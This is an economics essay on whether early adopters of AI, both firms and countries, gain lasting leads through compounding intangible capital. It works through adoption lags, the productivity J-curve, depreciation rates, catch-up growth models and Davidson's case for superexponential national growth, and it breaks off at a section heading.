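# Compounding intangible capital and durable AI advantage

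## The argument and its premises

A general-purpose technology is one that firms use across most of the economy, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Electricity, the internal combustion engine and the computer are standard examples, and artificial intelligence (AI) is plausibly the newest. Such technologies raise living standards a great deal, but this tends to take decades because firms that buy the technology must also redesign their processes, train their people and put their data in order. Economists call the spending on these changes complementary investment. Much of it ends up as intangible capital, meaning lasting productive assets without physical form, such as software, data, designs, skills and ways of working.

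The delay matters to a dispute about AI and power. Several writers have concluded that if the benefits of AI come slowly, a firm or country that gets better AI a few months early should gain little from the head start. That conclusion does not address how long a lead lasts once an adopter has one. Early adopters may build up know-how, data and working AI systems that keep growing and that others find hard to copy. If so, their lead would widen over many years and last.

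### Why the benefits arrive late

Factory electrification is the best-known case. At first, owners kept the shafts and belts that carried power from one large engine to every machine, and only replaced steam with electricity. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the factory around the flow of work. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, places this shift between 1880 and 1930. The new motors saved energy, but he considers the increase in output per unit of capital and labour more important.

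In a 1990 paper quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, the economic historian Paul David explained why productivity growth lagged behind electrification. Factories built around steam or water power still worked, so replacing them early was unprofitable. Electric lighting and motors did not reach the halfway point of their spread until the 1920s, and productivity growth did not pick up until then.

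Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, expects AI to need the same kind of groundwork. Companies cannot "simply plug and play AI", he writes; they must first train workers, restructure the organisation and design new processes. Official statistics make the wait look longer than it is because they count the cost of this work but miss the asset it creates. Measured productivity therefore first dips and later overshoots, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. For earlier technologies, Syverson and two co-authors found that this understatement of productivity could last well over a decade. Past general-purpose technologies eventually raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two, which is modest by the standards of AI forecasts.

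### The case against a quick edge

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea of a quick edge its usual name, "decisive strategic advantage", which his 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines as a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. In the somewhat weaker version common in policy debate, the United States and China are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks, and whoever gets there first will dominate the world order for the foreseeable future.

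Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *AI as Normal Technology*, a widely read essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They distinguished inventing AI methods from making products, and both from adoption. They argued that each stage has its own speed limit, so the economic effects will take decades.

*AGI is not a milestone*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that being months ahead in the race for AGI "in a game of decades is of little consequence", because AI's economic effects unfold over decades. According to the essay, knowledge of how to build models spreads quickly because hundreds of thousands of technologists work on AI, mostly in private companies, and nobody can keep secrets at that scale. It put Chinese companies at most 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones in 2025.

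Using Syverson's figures, suppose AI adds 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and one country starts half a year before its rival. When the rival starts, the leader is ahead by 0.5 to 0.75 percent. If the two then grow at the same rate, the lead stays that size, which is far too small for world domination.

Narayanan and Kapoor's September 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology answers the objection that chatbots have spread rapidly by distinguishing deployment from use. A company can deploy a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but the extent of adoption depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users turned to them on any given day. Individual habits change slowly and fairly predictably. Institutional reform is much less certain.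 Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm in failing to modernise it.

Analysts who assume that AGI is coming have reached a similar view. According to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the first state to build AGI would still have to apply it to particular valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. That could sometimes prove unworkable.

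The argument does not depend on doubts about the technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative. They expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, and they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still think that human and organisational change will set the pace, but they now put more emphasis on people's ability to ease the bottlenecks. For example, they treat the objection that slow clinical trials will delay AI-designed drugs as a reason to start working on faster trials.

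Narayanan and Kapoor state some of the argument's limits. *AGI is not a milestone* leaves out military AI. In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they point out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for slow organisational adoption. Their argument about lags therefore covers little beyond economic advantage. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

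*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, rejects the starting premise that advanced AI will be slow to spread once it exists. The historical record favours Narayanan and Kapoor, who defend that premise. But no earlier general-purpose technology could draft new work processes, write the software for them and help to train the staff, and AI can already do some of each. How much this shortens the delay is unclear, and the adoption of the electric motor offers little guidance.

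### A slow payoff can still leave a lasting lead

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, a short lead in models is worth little, but a lead in adoption is worth more. They think the important question between great powers is which country better enables diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday productive use. They call the United States' lead over China in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training "the actual source of American competitive advantage", and add that no country can close such a gap overnight, however quickly it changes its policies.

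These remarks suggest that a lead would last. Whatever makes it slow for the leader to retrain staff and rebuild processes will also slow followers, who start later. The same delay therefore protects the leader afterwards, unless followers can do the work faster or more cheaply. The adoption-lag argument is sound against a sudden advantage, but it doesn't rule out a gradual one.

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a modelling study by Tobias Sytsma, examines advantage that builds gradually. In its simulations, early leads either fade, as technology spreads and capital takes time to adjust, or compound into extreme dominance. A leader can become dominant through self-improving AI, but also by learning from deployment data or by using profits to build infrastructure that the follower cannot match. A model like this can establish that such an outcome is possible, but evidence is needed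 to judge whether the real economy resembles the model.

The history of electricity gives some reason for doubt. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that Thomas Edison perhaps won the electricity race and got rich, but the balance of power did not change, and all developed countries now have electricity. This is good evidence that access to a technology evens out, but weaker evidence that skill in using it does. Good Authority's *Who Will Win the AI Race* discusses the work of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who studied Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan. He concludes that a country's capacity to spread new technology through its economy helps determine whether it turns innovations into lasting geopolitical advantage.

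### The five premises

The argument for a slow but durable advantage, one that lasts for many years against normal efforts to catch up, runs as follows.

1. Most of AI's value depends on complementary intangible investment.
2. The assets that this investment creates build up with use, and those who have more of them add to them faster.
3. These assets are hard to buy or copy.
4. They lose value slowly.
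5. Leads held by firms add up to leads held by countries.

Conclusion: early adopters pull away and stay ahead.

Two hypothetical distributors of machine parts, Alder and Birch, illustrate the argument. They are the same size and can buy the same AI models, but Alder adopts them now and Birch in three years. In the meantime, Alder cleans up its parts records, has an AI system draft its price quotes, learns which quotes tend to go wrong, and reorganizes its sales office around checking those. When Birch buys the software, it will probably get a better and cheaper version, but it will still have all of that work to do.

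Economists would compare Alder and Birch by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Alder's know-how is not a measured input, so its effect shows up in TFP. If the TFP gap grows wide enough, Alder is a frontier firm, one of the most productive in its industry, and Birch is a laggard, well below the frontier.

Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, each gain 10 units of know-how in every year of use, plus a fifth of what they already hold. Alder starts three years earlier and has 36 units when Birch starts from zero. Seven years later, Alder has 260 and Birch has 129. The gap has grown from 36 units to about 130, but Birch is still three years behind, so whether Alder has "pulled away" depends on whether the gap is measured in units or years. Without the extra fifth, the gap would stay at 30 units and matter less as both firms grew. If the extra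 fifth remained but know-how lost 40 percent of its value each year, the gap would shrink from 24 units to 5 over the same seven years.

Premise 1 would be false if Birch could switch on the software and get most of Alder's gain at once. One can test it by comparing firms that have the same tools but have reorganised to different degrees. If their gains look alike, the other premises no longer matter. Premise 1 would also be false if AI agents could design and run the new sales office by themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" of such drop-in replacements for workers, which is probably their biggest disagreement with the AI Futures Project.

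Premise 2 claims that a larger stock of know-how speeds up its own growth. This is harder to accept than the claim that firms learn from use, and diminishing returns would refute it. Alder learns a lot about where its system fails from its first thousand corrected quotes, but probably less from the next thousand. If so, Birch, with fewer corrections so far, would learn more from each new one than Alder does, and the gap would close without any special effort by Birch.

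Much of the doubt about premise 3 arises because people can carry what they learn from one firm to another. OpenAI already sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help fit AI into their work. Someone who has done this for one parts distributor can presumably do it faster for the next. Governments have struggled to stop such movement. In *Diffuse and Democratize*, a student essay that draws on Ding's work, Masoud (2026) writes that Britain tried to keep its skilled steam engineers from emigrating during the Industrial Revolution, but many left anyway and industrial capacity spread. Masoud also reports Ding's wider claim that no great power has ever monopolised a general-purpose technology. The strongest evidence against premise 3 would be a record of laggards reaching the frontier for a small fraction of what the leaders spent.

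Whether premise 4 holds depends on depreciation, the yearly share of an asset's value lost to obsolescence, forgetting or departing staff. Know-how that nobody renews loses half its value in about six and a half years at 10 percent a year, and in about 16 months at 40 percent. If the workflows and test data that Alder built around one generation of models are useless with the next, its three years of work give it very little advantage, and the quick progress that Kapoor and colleagues expect makes this more likely. Slow depreciation also carries a risk. In David's account of electrification, the old factories delayed the change because they still worked. Alder could similarly be held back by a serviceable system built around the AI of its day, while Birch starts fresh with something better.

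Premise 5 fails if the gains go abroad, for instance when a multinational takes its methods to foreign branches or foreign customers benefit from lower prices. It also fails if frontier firms produce too small a share of the country's output. If they produce a tenth of it and AI makes them 30 percent more productive, the country as a whole gains about 3 percent.

Premises 3 and 5 are also in some tension. Know-how that foreign rivals cannot copy may be just as hard for domestic rivals to copy, so the better protected Alder is, the less lagging firms in its own country learn from it. Ding's argument concerns how widely a technology spreads within an economy, and a few leaders that no other firm can catch would not meet his condition. For a broad national lead to last, know-how has to spread more easily within a country than to other countries.

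## Intangible capital and how it is measured

When Alder cleans up its parts records and retrains its sales office, its accounts record the work as ordinary wages and consultants' fees. Some of that money has bought a lasting asset, and all five premises are about that asset. Economists therefore need a rule for telling investment from running costs when the spending doesn't produce a machine or building.

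Corrado, Hulten and Sichel, in *Intangible Capital and U.S. Economic Growth* (2009), take their rule from capital theory. Spending is investment if it gives up consumption now for the sake of more consumption later, whether it pays for a lathe or a training course. In practice they count spending whose effects last more than a year. They treat about 60 percent of advertising as investment, for example, and leave out advertisements for this week's sale. Their list of intangible assets has three categories:

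- Computerised information is mostly software.
- Innovative property comes from scientific research and development (R&D), and also from work on new designs, films and financial products.
- Economic competencies are brands and "firm-specific resources", which firms build through staff training and the time managers spend on making the business work better.

Firm-specific resources are the largest item of intangible investment. American businesses invested about $425 billion a year in them in 2000–03, over a third of the total and about two and a half times what they invested in computerised information. The figure is very rough. Corrado and colleagues estimated training costs from employer surveys, and management time from the revenues of consulting firms and the number and pay of executives.

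Some accountants object to calling any of this capital. Firms make many of these assets for their own use, so there is no sale price to show their value, and knowledge has no natural unit. Corrado and colleagues reply that firms also construct some of their own buildings, which everyone counts as capital. That settles how to classify the spending, but it is still hard to measure.

### Organisation capital

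Organisation capital is intangible capital in the form of firm-specific know-how held in routines, systems and teams. Most of it falls under the category of firm-specific resources. Edward Prescott and Michael Visscher named the idea in a 1980 paper, using the term for what a firm learns about its own people, such as who is good at which task and who works well together. A firm learns this by watching people work, which limits how fast it can grow. Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe later used the term for the knowledge that a manufacturing plant accumulates as it ages. Andrea Eisfeldt and Dimitris Papanikolaou argue that much of it lies in a firm's key employees, who can leave, so the shareholders never fully own it.

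Premise 3, the claim that know-how is hard to buy or copy, depends partly on who holds the know-how. If Alder's advantage lies in two people who understand why quotes go wrong, Birch can hire them, but if it lies in the habits of a whole office, Birch would more or less have to buy Alder.

Researchers often estimate organisation capital from selling, general and administrative expenses, a line in company accounts that covers most overheads. *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) starts from the 30 percent of this line that earlier studies treated as investment, and assigns a tenth of that 30 percent to software and the rest to organisation capital. The method is crude, since a firm that overspends on its head office will appear to own a lot of organisation capital.

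### What an AI adopter builds

Besides its clean parts records, new workflow and trained sales staff, Alder now has a test set of a few hundred past enquiries with correct answers, which it runs whenever it changes the system. It also has working agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. They look up stock, price an order and draft the reply, following Alder's rules about discounts and credit.

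Chips and data centres are tangible capital, and Alder owns neither. Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are intangible, but they belong to the developer. Better weights could give one AI company a lead over another, but they give Alder no lead over Birch, which can rent the use of the same ones. Alder rents the model inside the agents but owns the rules, the connections to its records and the test set.

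Little intangible capital appears on a balance sheet. Bounfour and colleagues point out that firms book even their AI subscriptions as running costs. They estimate these fees using a survey of Japanese companies, in which information and communication costs made up 3 percent of overheads, and add the estimate to each firm's software assets. This correction makes sense for national statistics, but it is less useful for judging a firm's lead, because a rival such as Birch can take out the same subscription next month.

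### Which properties protect a lead

In *Restarting the Future* (2022), a Productivity Institute podcast about their book of the same name, Jonathan Haskel and Stian Westlake say that intangible assets tend to differ from machines and buildings in four ways: they are scalable, their costs are sunk, their benefits spill over to other firms, and they are worth more in combination.

The last property, which Haskel and Westlake call synergy, contributes the most to a durable lead. Westlake says that the large technology platforms owe their value to the way users, developers and source code interact, as if the assets multiplied one another. If they did multiply, a firm with half as much of each of the three assets as a rival would get only an eighth of the rival's value. Birch could copy Alder's workflow and still gain little if its own parts records were disorganized.

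Because of spillovers, a firm that invests in an idea cannot be sure of keeping the benefits. Others can copy the idea despite intellectual property law. If Alder's customers describe its new quoting process to Birch, Birch benefits from several failed experiments that Alder ran, without repeating them.

Scalability can help both the leader and its rivals. Westlake's example is Uber, which can use the same scheduling algorithm in city after city, while a traditional taxi firm has to buy or lease more cars. Alder could likewise extend its system to a second branch at little cost. But a software company that solves the quoting problem once can also sell the solution to every distributor in the country, which helps Birch catch up.

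An asset is sunk if its owner cannot get the money back by selling it. When a firm fails, it can sell its vehicles, but its research and brands are often worth much less to anyone else. Birch therefore cannot buy Alder's know-how second-hand. Banks are also reluctant to lend against such assets, so a follower with little cash may struggle to pay for its own. Alder bears a risk too, since it will recover almost nothing if its system becomes obsolete.

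*The Economics of Intangible Capital* (Crouzet, Eberly and colleagues, 2022) traces these properties to the facts that many people can use an intangible asset at once and that it has to be stored in something. *Intangible capital, non-rivalry, and growth* (2023) adds that cheaper copying lets an owner use an asset in more places but can also make outsiders harder to exclude, which can slow growth where property rights are weak.

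AI plausibly strengthens both effects. Some of what Alder's staff used to keep in their heads is now written down as instructions and test cases. Alder can copy these files to a new branch in an afternoon, and a departing employee can copy them just as quickly. The economist Diane Coyle says on The Productivity Institute's podcast that databases have all four properties, and that giving companies exclusive rights over data limits its economic benefit. If governments acted on that view, the parts of Alder's lead that rest on data would be easier to erode.

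### How the stock grows and decays

Economists keep track of intangible capital with the same equation they use for machines:

K next year = (1 − δ) × K + investment

Here K is the stock of the asset and δ (delta) is its yearly rate of depreciation. Suppose Alder spends $100,000 a year on know-how that depreciates at 40 percent. Its stock is worth $100,000 after the first year, $160,000 after the second and $196,000 after the third. The stock can't grow past $250,000, because at that level it would lose $100,000 a year, as much as Alder spends. With 20 percent depreciation, the ceiling would be $500,000. Birch would approach the same ceiling as Alder if it spent the same amount.

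Corrado and colleagues published depreciation rates that researchers still use. The table gives these rates and shows how an asset would lose value at each one if nobody renewed it. The examples from Alder match the categories only roughly because the categories are much older than today's AI systems.

| Asset | Example at Alder | Yearly depreciation | Time to lose half its value | Left after five years |
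|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | New product designs | 20% | 3.1 years | 33% |
| Computerised information | Cleaned records, test set, agents' instructions | 33% | 1.7 years | 14% |
| Firm-specific resources, including training | New workflow, trained staff | 40% | 1.4 years | 8% |
| Brand equity | Reputation for quick quotes | 60% | 9 months | 1% |

If these rates are right, premise 4 (that the assets lose value slowly) is false for most of what an AI adopter builds, and Alder could stay ahead only by continuing to invest.

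These depreciation rates rest on weak evidence, however. Corrado and colleagues call them assumptions and say that relatively little is known about how fast intangibles depreciate. The evidence is strongest for R&D, but even there the estimates in the studies they cite range from 11 to 26 percent. The 40 percent rate for firm-specific resources matters most for this argument, and Bounfour and colleagues still took it from the 2009 paper when they estimated organisation capital in 2026. None of the rates allows for the obsolescence that new AI models may cause.

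The stock equation does not specify what determines investment, so it also leaves premise 2 open. If Alder invests the same sum every year, its stock levels off. For its lead to compound, the existing stock would have to make new investment cheaper or more productive. Corrado and colleagues allow for this in their model by assuming that past knowledge helps to produce new knowledge, as when research makes a firm's researchers better at research. They do not measure how strong this effect is.

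### The productivity J-curve

The J-curve comes from a model by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*. Two years at Alder show how it works.

Suppose Alder normally uses 100 units of labour and capital to produce 100 units of output, so its TFP is 1. This year it moves 5 units of labour from selling parts to building the quoting system. Statisticians still count 100 units of input but see only 95 units of output, so measured TFP falls to 0.95. Alder actually produced 95 units of sales and 5 units of a new asset, so its true productivity has not changed.

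The next year, everyone goes back to selling parts, and the new system raises sales to 103. Measured TFP is now 1.03. The figure is wrong again, because Alder used an input that nobody counted, the quoting system. If that input contributed 3 units, true TFP is still 1. Measured productivity has dipped and then overshot, roughly in the shape of a J.

The same thing happens to growth rates in a whole economy. A 2018 version of the paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues gives a formula for the error, which for one type of capital is:

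true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (m − 1) × s × (growth of investment − growth of capital)

Here s is measured investment in the new technology as a share of output, and m is the total value that each dollar of that investment creates, including hidden intangibles. If m is 1, there are no hidden intangibles and no error. Suppose m is 2, s is 4 percent, investment grows by 15 percent a year and the capital stock grows by 5 percent. Official statistics then understate productivity growth by 0.4 percentage points. If investment later stops growing while the capital stock still grows by 5 percent, the statistics overstate productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points. In the long run, investment and the capital stock grow at the same rate and the error disappears, even though firms keep building intangibles.

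In the model, a firm gives up more and more output the faster it tries to build capital. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say this helps explain why companies cannot copy a rival's capital stock at once without paying more. Birch would spend more to do three years of Alder's work in one year than to spread it over three. This supports premise 3, although it is an assumption of the model.

Second, firms may use hidden intangibles to make more hidden intangibles. The uncounted output and input then partly cancel out, so the J-curve is shallower. If know-how compounds as premise 2 requires, official productivity figures may show little sign of it while it is happening.

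### Estimating hidden capital from share prices

Nobody can observe m directly, so Brynjolfsson and two colleagues inferred it from the stock market. If investors value a company at far more than its recorded assets, they may be paying for assets that the accounts leave out. In the 2018 version, they compared the market values of listed American companies since 1961 with the companies' total assets and accumulated R&D. Each dollar of ordinary assets was associated with about one dollar of market value, as expected, while each dollar of R&D was associated with roughly two to three dollars, depending on what else they controlled for. They interpreted the excess over one dollar as the value of hidden intangibles plus the cost of putting new capital in place.

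Brynjolfsson and colleagues then applied multipliers of this kind to national investment figures, counted the hidden investment as both an output and an input, and recalculated TFP. Adjusting for intangibles related to R&D made little difference, because firms have invested in R&D steadily for decades and the errors from omitting the hidden investment as an output and as an input now nearly cancel. But adjusting for intangibles related to computer hardware and software raised their estimate of the level of American TFP at the end of 2017 to 15.9 percent above the official measure, a gap that had built up over many years.

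The result depends heavily on the multiplier for computers, which is uncertain. According to Bounfour and colleagues, the 2021 paper used a set of plausible values for software and did not estimate one. An earlier study by Brynjolfsson and two other co-authors associated each dollar of computer capital with up to $11.80 of market value. The standard error was about $4, so the 95 percent confidence interval would be roughly $4 to $20. Hidden investment is probably large at either end of that range, which supports premise 1, but 15.9 percent is much too precise.

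A more basic objection is that the method assumes firms are competitive and share prices are correct. A company's shares may be expensive because it has market power and can charge high prices, or because investors are too optimistic. In either case, the method would count the extra value as hidden know-how.

In *Rents and Intangible Capital*, Crouzet and Eberly (2023) examine why American companies have invested so little in recent years despite their high market values. They divide the gap between investment and market value into three parts: the value of intangibles that firms already have, rents on physical capital, and rents on intangibles, where rents are profits above the competitive level. The two parts that involve intangibles explain a significant share of the gap, especially in fast-growing sectors, so market power alone is a poor explanation.

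Counting rents on intangibles as capital, however, overstates how much firms have built. These rents can still help in judging durability. If Alder earns unusually high profits from its quoting system year after year, rivals have presumably failed to copy it. A patent could also stop them from copying it, so such profits do not prove that the know-how itself is hard to acquire.

Dividing up market value cannot show whether investors were too optimistic. In the 2018 version, the multiplier for R&D stayed near 3 when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for differences between industries and years. An industry-wide boom is therefore unlikely to fully explain the multiplier, but investors could still have overrated the most research-heavy firms within each industry.

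Bounfour and colleagues applied the method to listed companies in five countries between 2006 and 2020. They found a large effect only in the United States, where official figures understated yearly TFP growth by up to 1.4 percentage points because of software, and by up to 1.6 points once R&D and organisation capital were included. The software effect was below 0.4 points for most of the period in Germany and Britain, and flat in France and Japan. Britain showed a J-curve for organisation capital, with official growth up to 0.8 points too low at first and then too high after 2018. They conclude that firms in continental Europe and Japan have avoided costly reorganisation, and that the true productivity gap with the United States is wider than the official one.

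That conclusion is uncertain because American shares may simply have been more expensive relative to the assets behind them, which would produce much the same pattern. The software data are also thin, because the study estimates each firm's software mainly from its industry's average. And when a country's multiplier came out below 1, Bounfour and colleagues treated it as an anomaly, possibly due to inefficient markets, and replaced it with the figure for all five countries together. They accepted high multipliers as real, even though share prices can be too high as well as too low. Setting the low multipliers to 1 did not change the conclusions, but the result depends on the high American ones.

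Later productivity figures provide a check that does not rely on share prices. If American firms built large hidden assets in the 2010s, measured productivity growth should eventually have risen. It rose from 1.5 percent a year in the previous business cycle to 2.1 percent in the one that began in late 2019. Bounfour and colleagues attribute the increase to digitalisation in the service sector. The timing is consistent with their explanation but does not confirm it, because the pandemic disrupted the economy in the same years.

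## Head starts, constant lags and compounding leads

Estimates of intangible capital show how far ahead a firm is today. Whether it stays ahead depends on how the gap changes afterwards. "Pulling ahead" can mean three different things:

- A head start is a one-time lead in a stock of assets or experience, after which both sides add to their stocks at the same rate.
- With a constant lag, the follower traces the leader's path a fixed number of years later.
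- A compounding lead raises the leader's own rate of accumulation, so that the ratio between leader and follower grows.

Premise 2, the claim that those with more know-how add to it faster, requires a compounding lead. But a constant lag can also leave a large gap in income if growth is fast enough.

### Why a head start fades

Suppose Alder and Birch each spend $100,000 a year on know-how that depreciates at 20 percent a year, and Alder starts three years earlier. Alder has $244,000 of know-how when Birch starts. Both then add the same amount each year, so the difference between them shrinks by 20 percent a year. After ten years, about 11 percent of it remains (0.8 to the tenth power). Alder then has about $473,000 and Birch $446,000, a lead of 6 percent. At 40 percent depreciation, less than 1 percent of the original difference would remain after ten years.

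Birch still reaches every level exactly three years after Alder did, but the delay no longer matters because Alder has grown so little in the last three years. When the lag is constant, the leader is ahead only by the amount it grew during that lag.

### What a constant lag costs

Economies usually keep growing, so a lag between them need not fade in this way. If a follower trails by D years and the leader grows at a steady rate g, the leader's income is (1 + g)^D times the follower's.

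| Leader's yearly growth | Six months behind | Three years behind | Ten years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| 5% | 1.02 | 1.16 | 1.63 |
| 18% | 1.09 | 1.64 | 5.23 |

The fullest application of this arithmetic to AI is *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), a post by Rafael Latham-Proença, a grantmaker at the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving. He asks what happens to poor countries if transformative AI sharply accelerates growth in the leading economies but reaches poorer ones late. He compares countries to cyclists in a race. When the leader reaches a downhill stretch, a constant 30-second gap grows in metres, even if everyone pedals equally hard.

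His model treats production as a long list of tasks, each of which either a person or a machine can do. If machines do a share f of the tasks, output is

Y = (K / f)^f × (L / (1 − f))^(1 − f)

where K is the stock of machines and L is the number of workers. Doing a lot of one task cannot make up for skipping another. As long as people must do some of the tasks, extra machines therefore add less and less. When f reaches 1, that bottleneck is gone and machines can make more machines. Growth then depends on how much machines produce, how much of it people invest and how fast machines wear out. Latham-Proença takes his figure of 18 percent a year from a simulation by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. There, each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year, investment takes 56 percent of output, and capital depreciates at 10 percent (0.56 × 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.18).

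A firm automates a task once a machine does it more cheaply than a worker. Machine costs fall everywhere, but poor countries reach this point later because their wages are lower and their machines cost more to finance and power. Missing complementary investment adds to the delay. China's car plants already use robots, so a better robot can slot in, while Zambia would have to build the plants first. The technical note to the post, Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, gives the delay as

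D = h × log₂(cost disadvantage)

where h is the time in which machine costs halve. If they halve every three years, and the ratio of machine costs to labour costs is ten times less favourable in the poor country, it automates each task about ten years later.

In the central case, the leading economies take 15 years to automate fully and the followers start 10 years later. Latham-Proença compares two futures for the low- and middle-income countries outside China, one with this delay and one without. AI eventually adds 16 percentage points to yearly growth in both. The ratio of income without the delay to income with it rises until year 25, when the delayed path also gets the full boost, and then stays at 4.95. This is slightly below the 5.23 in the table because it counts only the growth that AI adds, compounded continuously. The ratio doesn't include the existing gap between rich and poor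 countries.

Nearly all of this gap comes from the assumed growth rate. If AI instead adds 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, a ten-year delay lowers income by about 10 to 14 percent. Latham-Proença presents 18 percent as a benchmark for full automation and assumes that robots will be able to do most physical work.

How long the gap lasts depends on what happens after year 25. If fast growth continues everywhere, the gap stays where it is. If growth in the leading economies falls back to normal, the followers still have several years of fast growth left and the gap closes. Followers could also start to outgrow the leaders, but Coefficient Giving argues that this would require growth to come from ideas that anyone can copy for free. Machines, unlike such ideas, have owners and must be paid for. Alder's know-how is somewhere in between, since Birch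 could copy the files but would still have to adapt them to its own business.

### Lags that shrink and followers that stall

Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps, the economists who introduced a constant lag of this kind, were already dissatisfied with it. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, began with a model in which the technology in use today equals the best technology available w years ago, with w shorter where managers are better educated. They then called it unreasonable to suppose that the lag does not depend on how profitable the unused techniques are. In their alternative, a follower improves faster the further behind it is, and in the long run

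(leader's level − follower's level) / follower's level = λ / φ

where λ is the leader's growth rate and φ measures how quickly the follower closes a gap. Suppose φ is 10 percent a year. A leader growing at 2 percent then stays 20 percent ahead, which is a lag of about nine years. A leader growing at 18 percent stays 180 percent ahead, or 2.8 times the follower's level, but the lag is less than six years. Faster progress still widens the income gap, though by much less than a fixed ten-year lag would.

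Latham-Proença's own formula supports the same conclusion. If machine costs halve every 18 months instead of every three years, the lag falls from ten years to five and, with the same boost to growth, the final ratio falls from 4.95 to 2.2. He acknowledges that a fast takeoff and a long lag are hard to reconcile, and that very high returns could lead to earlier adoption, unless the obstacle is something like a shortage of electricity or skills.

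Some followers, however, never catch up. Income per person in Mali was roughly a fifth of Britain's in 1800, during the Industrial Revolution, and is about a twenty-fifth today. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, whose historical data Latham-Proença uses to set the lag, found that new technologies now reach poor countries sooner but that the gap in how intensively countries use them has widened.

Latham-Proença accepts that the AI boost could be smaller in poor countries as well as later, and that no choice of D can represent a smaller boost. Under his formula, an economy that automates only three-quarters of the tasks people do today ends up growing at 12.1 percent instead of 18 percent. The leader's income relative to such a follower's would double about every twelve years for as long as the difference lasted. That is much worse for the follower than a ten-year delay, and it would happen even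 if the leader's size did not speed up its growth.

### When size speeds up growth

In a compounding lead, being ahead makes the leader grow faster. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) applies this idea to economies. If two countries grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio between them never changes, so an American economy eight times the size of Britain's stays eight times the size. Davidson thinks this could change after AGI, because a country could turn output into more AI and robots, which would produce still more output. Growth would then be superexponential, meaning the growth rate would keep rising. He notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

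He illustrates the argument with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant that all countries share. The equation makes a country's growth rate proportional to its output. Suppose the leader starts at 2 and grows at 4 percent, while the follower starts at 1 and grows at 2 percent.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
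| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| 24 | 50.0 | 1.9 | 26.0 |

The leader's output becomes infinite in year 25, so the equation can only describe a period before physical limits take over. The follower reaches an output of 2 in that same year, 25 years after the leader did. The lead in output can therefore compound while the lag in years stays constant. The ratio between their outputs grows without limit only because growth keeps accelerating.

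Trade weakens the argument because countries that trade with each other grow more like a single economy, so what counts is the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, and he finds it plausible that the United States could reach that share alone through AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70 percent.

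No country makes everything it needs, least of all advanced chips, so leaving the world trading system would be expensive. Davidson thinks a leader might accept the cost if it could grow fast enough to recover within weeks or months, or might separate from the others gradually. He also considers whether members of a winning bloc would fear being left behind next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the other 25. He replies that a shared ideology could hold such a bloc together, and that if the leader were a single country, its government could stop part of the country from splitting off.

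The objection he finds fairly convincing is technological diffusion. Followers can copy technologies that the leader had to discover, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. They can take products apart and train their own models on the answers of a model they rent. American AI companies would also have strong reasons to sell abroad, since most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. If an American AI shows German workers how to build better robots in German factories, the robots and much of the practical knowledge will be in Germany.

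Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. That would mean blocking sales that its own companies want to make. He considers the most likely route to be an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

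This gives little reason to think that ordinary commercial adoption will widen a leader's advantage. The diffusion objection is also stronger for firms than for countries, because Alder can't block exports and its model suppliers also want to sell to Birch. Know-how would compound at Alder only if it grew from Alder's own stock faster than Birch could copy it or buy a substitute.

### Leads in ideas and leads in years

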